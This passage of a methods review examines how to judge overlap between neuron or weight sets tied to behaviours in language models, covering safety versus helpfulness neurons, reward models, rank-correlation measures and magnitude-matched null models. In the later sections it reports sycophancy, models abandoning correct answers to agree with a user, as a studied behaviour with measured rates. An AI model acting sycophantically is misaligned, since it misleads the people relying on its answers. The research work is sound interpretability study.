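Pandey's control tasks gave a better baseline for shared attention heads than random sets did. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, 2024) used whole training objectives as controls, then copied activations between models to test what the shared neurons do. They found that safety and helpfulness depend on largely the same neurons but require different activations from them. They suggest this explains the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that often comes with safety training. The study is probably the strongest case for interpreting an overlap as a conflict, because it has both a baseline and an intervention.

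### Scoring neurons by how much training changes them

In this study, a neuron is one of the values an MLP block computes before its last matrix. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 of them in each layer, about 352,000 in total. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on ordinary conversations. They then trained these models for safety with DPO on HH-Harmless, a dataset of human preferences between responses to people trying to get harmful answers.

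To score the neurons, they had the model from before safety training answer 200 prompts. They ran both models on these same prompts and answers and recorded each neuron's activation on every answer token:

change score = √( average over answer tokens of (activation after safety training − activation before)² )

A high score means that safety training changed what the neuron does, but the change may not affect safety. To test this, Chen and colleagues copied the activations of the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons from the safety-trained model into the model before safety training, which recovered over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance. Copying the activations of random neurons, with the same number in each layer, did not have this effect. They kept 20,000 as their cutoff, which is 5.7% of the neurons in Llama-2-7B, 4.4% in Mistral-7B and 2.9% in Gemma-7B.

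The top sets for safety and helpfulness shared about 15,000 neurons, an overlap of 75%. The uniform null predicts about 1,140 in Llama-2-7B, so the observed overlap is 13 times the chance level, and the chance-corrected overlap is 0.73.

The overlap in Llama-2-7B is so large that it cannot be explained by both sets being concentrated in the same layers. Two random sets of 20,000 neurons would share 75% of their members only if both came from the same 26,700 neurons. That is less than two and a half layers' worth, and the safety neurons are spread over many layers.

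Activation size is a more serious alternative explanation. Chen and colleagues trained with (IA)³, which multiplies activations by learned factors and leaves the original weights unchanged. Changing a neuron's factor by 10% changes its activation by 10%, which is a larger absolute change for a more active neuron. Neurons that are active on most text will therefore tend to score high whatever the training objective. Activation size thus influences both the safety and helpfulness scores, as weight size influenced both the SNIP and Wanda scores.

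### Other objectives as a baseline

Chen and colleagues repeated the training and scoring with seven preference datasets: two on safety, two on helpfulness, two on reasoning and one on information extraction. They compared the resulting rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and averages 0 when they are unrelated.

In Llama-2-7B, the safety and helpfulness rankings correlated highly with each other and much less with those for reasoning and information extraction. The paper shows the correlations as a colour map. Mistral-7B gave a similar pattern. Gemma-7B gave anomalous results for the smaller safety dataset, which Chen and colleagues attribute to insufficient training data.

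These comparisons provide a baseline that random sets cannot. All the rankings in a model come from the same kind of training and the same score, so any correlation these produce on their own should also appear between safety and reasoning. If activation size alone produced the high correlation between safety and helpfulness, the other correlations should have been high too. They weren't, so safety and helpfulness must have something else in common.

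The safety and helpfulness rankings may correlate because the texts are similar in style. HH-Harmless, the larger safety dataset, and HH-Helpful, one of the helpfulness datasets, are two halves of one collection of open-ended conversations with an assistant. The reasoning and extraction data look quite different, and neurons that are active in conversation may be inactive in a mathematical solution. The other helpfulness dataset is a partial check because it comes from a different source, but it also consists of responses to people's questions. Training on a preference unrelated to safety, such as one for shorter answers in the same conversations, would give a more demanding baseline. If the resulting ranking also correlated highly with the safety ranking, the correlation between safety and helpfulness would reflect conversation in general.

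The datasets also range in size from 740 training examples for the smaller safety set to about 349,000 for one helpfulness set. One of the reasoning sets has only 984, so the explanation offered for Gemma's anomaly could apply to it too. Too little training can make a ranking unreliable, which limits how highly it can correlate with any other ranking. If repeated runs on the reasoning data had a correlation of only 0.5, the expected correlation between reasoning and safety would be at most about 0.7, even if the underlying rankings were identical. For safety, Chen and colleagues trained with five random seeds and found overlaps and rank correlations above 0.95. They don't report this check for the other objectives, so the baseline may be too low.

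### Exchanging the activations of the shared neurons

A correlation cannot show whether two objectives use the same neurons in compatible ways. To test this, Chen and colleagues took one model trained for safety and one trained for helpfulness, and copied the activations of the 15,000 shared neurons from one into the other:

1. Run the model that supplies the activations on the text so far and record the shared neurons.
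2. Run the receiving model on the same text, with those neurons set to the recorded values.
3. Add the token that the receiving model then chooses, and repeat until the answer is complete.

Two trained models scored the answers, one for harm ("cost") and one for helpfulness. The changes below are from the first version of the paper, which was later revised.

| Model | Helpfulness activations in the safety model: cost | Helpfulness | Safety activations in the helpfulness model: cost | Helpfulness |
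|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +9.7 | +9.3 | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | +7.4 | +7.3 | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-7B | +2.8 | +2.1 | −8.3 | −2.9 |

A higher cost means the answers are less safe. Safety training had lowered Llama-2-7B's cost from −2.4 to −11.8, so a rise of 9.7 cancels the whole improvement. Mistral-7B also lost its whole improvement, while Gemma-7B lost about half.

Chen and colleagues infer that the alignment tax arises because safety and helpfulness require different activation patterns in the same neurons. The experiment shows that the two models differ on these neurons and that the difference affects their answers, but it is weaker evidence that no single pattern could serve both objectives. In Mistral-7B, patching the safety activations into the helpfulness model made it much safer and lowered its helpfulness by only 1.1, while patching the helpfulness activations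 into the safety model raised its helpfulness by 7.3. The patched helpfulness model therefore seems to have had much of both safety and helpfulness.

Some of the trade-off also comes from the choice of test questions. Both scores are based on answers to BeaverTails, a set of questions used to provoke harmful responses. Refusing such a question is safe but will usually score low for helpfulness, whichever neurons produced the refusal. The alignment tax matters most on ordinary questions, where a model could in principle be both safe and helpful, but the exchange was not tested on them.

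The direction of the changes also reveals little about the shared neurons in particular because, as Chen and colleagues note, patching a large enough portion of the neurons can always restore the behaviour of the model that supplies the activations. The test would need to show that the shared neurons transfer more of that behaviour than other neurons would. Judging by the earlier test with random neurons, a random set of 15,000 from the same layers would probably transfer little, but Chen and colleagues did not try this in the exchange.

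High-scoring neurons that are not shared would be a more useful control. Each top set has about 5,000 of these, which should be compared with 5,000 shared neurons that have similar change scores. The scores need to match because the effect of patching falls quickly further down the ranking, and shared neurons tend to rank higher than unshared ones. If patching the safety-only neurons made the helpfulness model just as safe without reducing its helpfulness, the trade-off would lie in the shared neurons, as Chen and colleagues propose. If it changed safety and helpfulness as much as patching the shared neurons did, being shared would not matter.

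### The same question in reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) include some of these controls in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 small reward models, which score responses by how much people would prefer them, on the same HH data, for helpfulness, for harmlessness or for both. They ranked neurons by average activation, took the top 10%, and found that the helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50%. Random sets with the same share of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%.

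The paper defines the measure as intersection over union (IoU). An IoU of 50% at this cutoff would make the shared neurons 6.7% of the model, but the paper reports under 5%, which fits an overlap fraction better. The chance-corrected overlap is 0.38 if the figures are IoUs and 0.29 if they are overlap fractions. The uniform null would give an IoU of only 5% or an overlap fraction of only 10%, so much of the overlap comes from shared layer preferences. Some of the rest may come from the pretrained model, since neurons that were very active there are likely to stay active after either kind of training. Comparing both sets with the pretrained model's top 10% would show how much comes from that source.

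Tanwar and Anatasova then set groups of neurons to zero in the models trained on both objectives. Removing the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Removing either unshared group lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The shared group is at most twice as large as each of the others, so size doesn't explain the difference. The shared neurons are clearly more important, but lower accuracy on both kinds of task isn't a sign that the objectives conflict.

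They see such a sign in the models trained on one objective, where zeroing the top neurons lowered accuracy on that objective's tasks and often raised it on the other's. However, ordinary damage to the models would do the same. Guessing scores 50% on a task with two options, and nearly all the changes on such tasks were towards 50%. For example, the harmlessness models preferred the right response on only 6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Zeroing the neurons raised this to 33%, which is closer to guessing, so the rise need not mean that those neurons had been suppressing helpfulness.

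Their patching test is closer to the exchange by Chen and colleagues. They copied activations into the model trained on both objectives, once from the helpfulness model and once from the harmlessness model. A task scored +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. The unshared neurons averaged +0.38, compared with 0 for their random counterparts. On helpfulness tasks, all four averages were within 0.09 of zero.

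This supports a conflict in the shared neurons, but only on harmlessness tasks, and even on those tasks the score doesn't measure the size of each change. The helpfulness and harmlessness models behave in nearly opposite ways on many of these tasks, so patching any neurons with enough influence should push the mixed model in opposite directions. Patches to the unshared neurons may have had effects too small for their direction to be informative. There is still no comparison with unshared neurons of similar influence.

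### Measures without a single cutoff

Chen and colleagues' rank correlations don't depend on the choice of 20,000, but a correlation over a whole list gives little weight to the top. If d is the difference between a unit's two ranks and N is the number of units, Spearman's correlation is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

Rank correlation gives a move of 100 places the same weight at the top of the list as at the bottom. If two rankings are identical except that the top 5% and the next 5% are swapped, their top-5% sets share no members, yet the correlation is 0.998. If the two rankings have the same top 5% in the same order but the orders of the remaining units are unrelated, the overlap is 100% and the correlation is only 0.14.

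Kendall's correlation is the share of unit pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It also gives every pair equal weight, wherever its units fall in the list. When the top set holds 5.7% of units, as in Llama-2-7B, both units are outside it in 89% of pairs and inside it in only 0.3%.

Most of those outside units may be irrelevant to either behaviour. Only 876 of Llama-2-7B's neurons had a change score above 0.1, and the lowest score in the top 20,000 was about 0.035. A correlation over all neurons therefore mainly compares the order of neurons that safety training barely changed, and general activity could easily be the main influence on that order. Restricting the correlation to neurons in either top set would make unrelated rankings appear strongly opposed, because nearly every remaining neuron would be high in one list and lower in the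 other.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) puts the weight at the top. If A_d is the overlap fraction of the two top-d sets, then

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A_d

where the sum runs over every d and p is between 0 and 1. With p = 0.9, the first ten cutoffs carry 65% of the weight. The average cutoff is 1/(1 − p), or 10, and the overlap expected by chance is about 10/N. RBO therefore replaces a sharp cutoff with a gradual one, which the researcher still has to choose. For sets of about 20,000 neurons, p would have to be 0.99995.

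*Rewired or Gated?*, which compares base and instruction-tuned models, reports several of these measures for the same rankings. It ranks both attention heads and the connections between components by their importance when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned.

| Model | Jaccard, top 10 | Jaccard, top 50 | Jaccard, top 1,000 | RBO (p = 0.9) | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
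| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Qwen has the highest Kendall correlation but the lowest RBO. Its versions agree slightly better than those of the other models over the whole list (87,000 to 390,000 connections, depending on the model), but clearly worse at the top. The top-10 Jaccard index doesn't show this difference because every model keeps eight of its top ten connections. RBO also depends on the order within the top ten, so it is lower when the first few connections differ.

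The study set its thresholds in advance, with an overlap above 0.6 counted as high and one below 0.3 as low. All three models have high overlap at 10 connections, but only Llama does at the study's chosen cutoff of 50. The study describes the overlaps at 1,000 connections as low for all three models, although they are intermediate by its own thresholds.

Rank correlations also depend on whether the scores keep their signs. In this study, the sign of a head's score shows which answer the head pushes towards. Qwen's Spearman correlation for heads was at least 0.82 with absolute scores but 0.65 with signed ones. The absolute version compares only how much each head matters, while the signed version also takes into account which answer it pushes towards.

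The study then replaced the outputs of the five heads that most favoured the prompt with their averages, and the models accepted the prompt's false claim less often, by 10 to 83 percentage points. As a control, it did the same to ten random sets of five heads from the same half of the layers. This changed the acceptance rate by 3 points or less on average, and no random set had as large an effect as the selected heads.

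Plotting the overlap fraction against k shows how overlap changes with k, which a single number cannot show. Under the uniform null, the expected curve is the straight line k/N. For Llama-3.2-3B's 672 heads, the standard deviation is nearly 4 percentage points at small k, so a band around the line helps rule out chance. The band would be too narrow to be useful for Llama-2-7B's 352,000 neurons, or for weights.

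For neurons, the curves for other pairs of objectives would make a better band. Chen and colleagues' models could be used to plot one curve for safety and helpfulness, several for safety and the unrelated objectives, and one for two safety runs with different seeds, which would serve as a practical ceiling. The gaps between these curves at each k would be more informative than any single curve's slope, because overlap can change with k even when the relationship between two rankings is constant, as in the constructed example.

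## Weights for sycophancy and for updating on context: random sets matched by matrix and magnitude

A sycophantic model gives up a correct answer because the user believes a wrong one. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that factual sycophancy is an excess of a useful behavior, which is changing an answer when an expert or a textbook contradicts it. In their tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%, so the less sycophantic model was also harder to correct.

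To see whether the two behaviours share weights, they measured overlap and ran an intervention in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their random control for the intervention also suggests a better null model for overlap.

### Choosing 1,000 weights

The selection method comes from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, who used it to find weights behind harmful answers. It gives each weight w two scores, where ℓ is the negative log-probability of a response:

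pruning score = average of −w × ∂ℓ/∂w over sycophantic responses

preservation score = average of |w × ∂ℓ/∂w| over ordinary responses

The preservation score is SNIP with the absolute value taken for each example. The pruning score keeps its sign, and a high value means that deleting the weight should make the sycophantic response less likely, so the set cannot include a weight that works against sycophancy. If two sets chosen this way share a weight, that weight supports both behaviours according to the linear estimate, whereas two SNIP sets could share a weight that supports one behaviour and opposes the other.

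The sycophantic responses were 512 answers to multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly when asked neutrally. A user then endorsed a wrong option or doubted the right one, and the model gave in. The ordinary responses were 256 answers to neutral factual questions and 256 Alpaca examples. The selection had three steps:

1. In each matrix, exclude the 0.005% of weights with the highest preservation scores.
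2. Rank the remaining weights in the matrix by pruning score and convert the ranks to percentiles.
3. Pool the percentiles from all matrices and take the 1,000 highest.

Because of the percentiles, every matrix supplies nearly the same share of its weights. In Llama, about eight weights come from each MLP matrix, two or three from each query or attention output matrix, and at most about one from each key or value matrix. The 1,000 weights are about 1.4 of every 10 million weights.

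### The matched random set

Zeroing the selected weights lowered the rate at which Llama gave in to the user from 57.4% to 37.5% on new questions with the same wording. In Qwen, the rate fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. To check that deleting any 1,000 similar weights would not do the same, Shapira and colleagues built a random set for each model:

1. Within each matrix, sort all the weights by absolute size and divide them into ten bins with equal numbers of weights.
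2. Count the targeted weights in each bin.
3. Draw the same number of untargeted weights at random, without replacement, from the same bin of the same matrix.
4. Combine the draws, which gives 1,000 weights in all, and set them to zero together.

With the random set zeroed, Llama still gave in 57.4% of the time and Qwen 50.8%. The number of deleted weights, their matrices and their approximate sizes therefore don't explain the effect. But this test is easy to pass, because 1,000 weights picked at random from about 7 billion would rarely matter to anything. Orgad and colleagues also found that deleting a matched random set did almost nothing, so they added a harder control, deleting the weights ranked just below the selected ones. This also made harmful answers less harmful, but not as much as deleting the top-ranked weights did. The same control for sycophancy would show how much the effect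 depends on the exact 1,000 weights selected.

Shapira and colleagues then measured how the deletion affected updating on reliable sources, which had played no part in the selection. They recorded how far a claim shifted the log-odds of an answer (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the total probability of the other options). The table shows how much deletion reduced this shift, as calculated from their figures.

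| Claim added to the question | Llama, user | Llama, reliable source | Qwen, user | Qwen, reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts the right answer | 50% | 53% | 30% | 25% |
| Asserts a wrong answer | 35% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| Doubts a wrong answer | 17% | 15% | 35% | 34% |
| Doubts the right answer | 11% | 13% | 39% | 41% |

The reductions are about as large for reliable sources as for users, so there is little evidence that the "sycophancy" weights are specific to users. General damage is unlikely to have caused the reductions, because none of the 12 benchmark scores fell by more than four percentage points in either model.

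In Llama, the deletion affected assertions much more than doubts. Perhaps some of the weights help the model repeat an option recommended in the prompt, which a doubt doesn't require. Qwen showed no such difference.

### How far the two sets overlap

For the overlap, Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection with 512 examples in which only reliable sources made claims. They also repeated the sycophancy selection with newly sampled examples, using three random seeds. Finally, they used TriviaQA, a collection of open-answer questions, to select a set of weights for factual recall.

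| Sets compared | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, different samples | 69.9% | 84.7% |
| Sycophancy and reliable sources | 30.2% | 38.8% |
| Sycophancy and reliable sources, false claims only | 28.2% | 37.5% |
| Sycophancy and factual recall | 0.7% | 1.0% |

They conclude that the two behaviours share a mechanism. They give no random baseline for these overlaps, but a uniform null would add little because the overlaps far exceed it. In Llama, the expected overlap under this null is 0.00014 weights, while the sycophancy and reliable-source sets share 388, or 2.7 million times chance. The factual recall set shares only about ten weights with the sycophancy set, which is still 70,000 times chance. A stratified null with a fixed count per matrix barely changes the expected overlap, because the percentiles already equalise the matrices' shares.

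Factual recall is a more useful baseline. Its scores include the same weight sizes, so weight size alone probably doesn't explain an overlap of 30–39%. But its format also differs from that of the other two tasks, because TriviaQA requires a written answer and they require an option letter. Excluding weights that matter for neutral multiple-choice answers removes some of this difference, but weights that copy a recommended option into the answer could remain. A closer control would tell the model to repeat a named option without saying whether it is right. If the resulting set overlapped heavily with the sycophancy set, the shared weights might serve copying more than belief revision.

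### From a pruning control to a null model for overlap

Shapira and colleagues use the magnitude-matched set only as a control for pruning, but the same idea can also serve as a null model for overlap. We keep the sycophancy set fixed and count how many weights the reliable-source set has in each magnitude bin of each matrix. We then draw the same number of weights at random from each bin and count how many are in the sycophancy set. Repeating the draw gives a distribution, and the formula for the stratified expectation gives its average, with the magnitude bins of each matrix in place of layers.

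An overlap null can use the same sampling procedure as a pruning control, except that it must draw from every weight in the bin, including those in either set. A pruning control leaves out the targeted weights because deleting some of them would reproduce part of the effect. In an overlap null, leaving out the sycophancy set would make the expected overlap zero by construction.

If the random draw left out only the reliable-source set, the expected overlap would depend on the observed overlap. Suppose a bin of 1,000 weights contains 500 from each set, with 400 in both. Drawing 500 from the whole bin gives an expected overlap of 250 with the sycophancy set. Without the reliable-source set, only 500 weights are available, and 100 of them are sycophancy weights. The expected overlap would then be 100, and the observed 400 would look much further above chance.

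Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, built a null of this kind for sentences. They had language models pick the most important fifth of the sentences in a document, and two leading models shared 62.3% of their choices. Uniform random selection would give an expected overlap of 20%. But both models favoured sentences in similar positions and of similar lengths, so Nakayashiki and Watanabe replaced each sentence with a random draw from those of similar position and length, including the sentence itself. This raised the expected overlap to 42.0% and lowered the ratio of observed to expected overlap from 3.1 to 1.5.

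They also describe two errors that could easily occur with weights. In an earlier version, separate draws could land on the same sentence, so the random sets shrank by 6–21% and the expected overlap was too low. Narrow bands also left 27.5% of the sentences with no possible replacement but themselves. Doubling the tolerance for position and length reduced this to 4.3%. If most units can only replace themselves, the random sets are nearly identical to the original ones, and any overlap looks like chance.

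Ten bins per matrix have the opposite weakness when the sets are very small. They can raise the expected overlap to at most ten times the stratified null, even if all the selected weights are in the top bins. In Llama, the top bin of an MLP matrix holds about 5.9 million weights, while the selection takes about eight from the whole matrix. Those eight could be far larger than most weights in their bin. Orgad and colleagues match size more closely by using 20 bins with boundaries based on the sizes of the selected weights. Calculating the expected overlap at several bin widths would show whether the result depends on bin width.

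### One overlap against five comparisons

The numbers in this example are invented. A model has 1,000,000 weights, with 100,000 in a small matrix and 900,000 in a large one. Its safety and utility sets contain 10,000 weights each, of which 2,000 are shared. Each set has 4,000 weights from the small matrix and 6,000 from the large one. Each matrix's weights are divided by magnitude into ten equal bins. In each set, 3,000 of the weights from the small matrix and 4,200 of those from the large matrix are in their matrix's top bin. The rest are spread evenly over the other nine bins.

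Under the uniform null, the expected overlap is 10,000²/1,000,000 = 100 weights. With a fixed count per matrix, it is 4,000²/100,000 + 6,000²/900,000 = 200. With a fixed count per magnitude bin, the top two bins contribute 3,000²/10,000 + 4,200²/90,000 = 1,096 and the other bins add 15, for a total of 1,111.

| Comparison | Question it answers | Shared weights | Observed overlap as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
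| Uniform null | Do the sets have anything in common? | 100 | 20 |
| Fixed count per matrix | Do they share more than a preference for certain matrices? | 200 | 10 |
| Fixed magnitude bins | Do they share more than a preference for large weights in those matrices? | 1,111 | 1.8 |
| Scores from an unrelated task | Are they more alike than other pairs of tasks scored this way? | 1,600 | 1.25 |
| Two halves of the same dataset | How much would they overlap if the behaviours were the same? | 8,000 | 0.25 |

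Matching on magnitude thus lowers the ratio to chance from 20 to 1.8, and the drop was even larger in a real comparison. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared the main directions in which different models' word predictions vary. The overlap between models from different families was 0.698. A null that shuffled the words gave 0.025, while one that kept how far each word's probability moved but randomised the directions gave 0.636. The overlap was 28 times the shuffled null but only 1.1 times the matched one. This study compared directions in the models' outputs rather than sets of weights, but matching on size had the same kind of effect.

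A single task is a weak reference for the unrelated-task comparison because it may be unusual. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) computes the overlap of important neurons for pairs drawn from 46 tasks. It then takes the average overlap for pairs in the same domain minus the average for pairs in different domains, and shuffles the domain labels 10,000 times to see how large a difference could arise by chance.

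Overlap between the sets for unrelated tasks also depends on the type of unit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most to each of six tasks. Sets for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, largely because they contained the same MLP blocks. Deleting another task's set reduced accuracy on a task about as much as deleting its own set. Sets of individual neurons overlapped only between closely related tasks.

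### Ceilings from repeated samples

A low overlap can also mean that the selection is unstable. To estimate the highest overlap to expect, a researcher can split one behaviour's examples in half, select a top-k set from each half and measure the overlap between the two sets. Each half has fewer examples, so its ranking is noisier and the estimate is usually too low. Shapira and colleagues avoid this by drawing full-sized samples, although samples from a limited pool may share examples, which inflates the overlap.

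The raw overlap between sycophancy and updating is 30.2% in Qwen and 38.8% in Llama. If the factual recall overlap is the floor and the overlap between samples is the ceiling, these values are 43% of the way from floor to ceiling in Qwen and 45% in Llama. The gap between the raw overlaps therefore mostly reflects the less stable selection in Qwen.

They measured stability only for sycophancy. If the reliable-source selection were less stable, the true ceiling would be lower and the two behaviours would be closer than these percentages suggest. When comparing models with people, Picozzi corrects for noise in both by dividing their similarity by the square root of the product of their split-half similarities.

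The ceiling must also use the same scoring method and the same model. In Li and Subramani's study, two methods applied to the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, less than half the index for different tasks scored with one method. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that answers from two Google models agreed slightly more than GPT-5.4's first and second answers did, so one model's self-agreement is not an upper limit for other pairs.

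### When matching removes real sharing

Matching on magnitude treats overlap as chance if it arises because both sets tend to contain large weights. But both behaviours may depend on large weights, and the matched null would then subtract a real connection between them. Fernandez and colleagues found a link between large weights and high curvature, which gives this objection some support. However, in their digit classifier, the largest weights overlapped considerably less with the high-curvature directions than the best possible set of the same number of weights did.

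Picozzi's result is ambiguous in the same way. The matched null accounts for 91% of the overlap, but Picozzi attributes that part to the models' similar output distributions, which are a real similarity. Only the remaining 9% is evidence that the models share directions beyond what their similar output distributions explain.

The reply to the objection is that each null tests a different claim. Someone who wants to know whether deleting safety weights will also delete utility weights needs the raw overlap, whatever its cause. The matched null tests the narrower claim that two behaviours select the same weights from among those of similar size. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which tests whether a direction in a model's activations affects its answers, states the question that each of its nulls addresses. A random direction with typical activation statistics tests whether any ordinary direction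 would have the effect. Shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure would produce the effect by itself.

What to match therefore depends on the hypothesis. Orgad and colleagues match on matrix and magnitude but not on row or neuron, because they regard those as part of what they are testing. If harmful answers depend on particular neurons, a control drawn from the same neurons could hide that dependence.

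A stricter approach requires a result to beat every null. In one audit, *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) compares each result with the highest 95th percentile among all its nulls. This test suits the narrowest claim, but a result that fails it may still support a broader one.

Shapira and colleagues claim that sycophancy and updating share a mechanism that factual recall does not explain. Comparisons with the unrelated task and the ceiling test this claim most directly, and both support a partial link. A magnitude-matched null with ten bins would add little, because it could predict at most about 0.0015 shared weights in Llama, where the two sets share 388. Adding more unrelated tasks in the same multiple-choice format would test the claim better.
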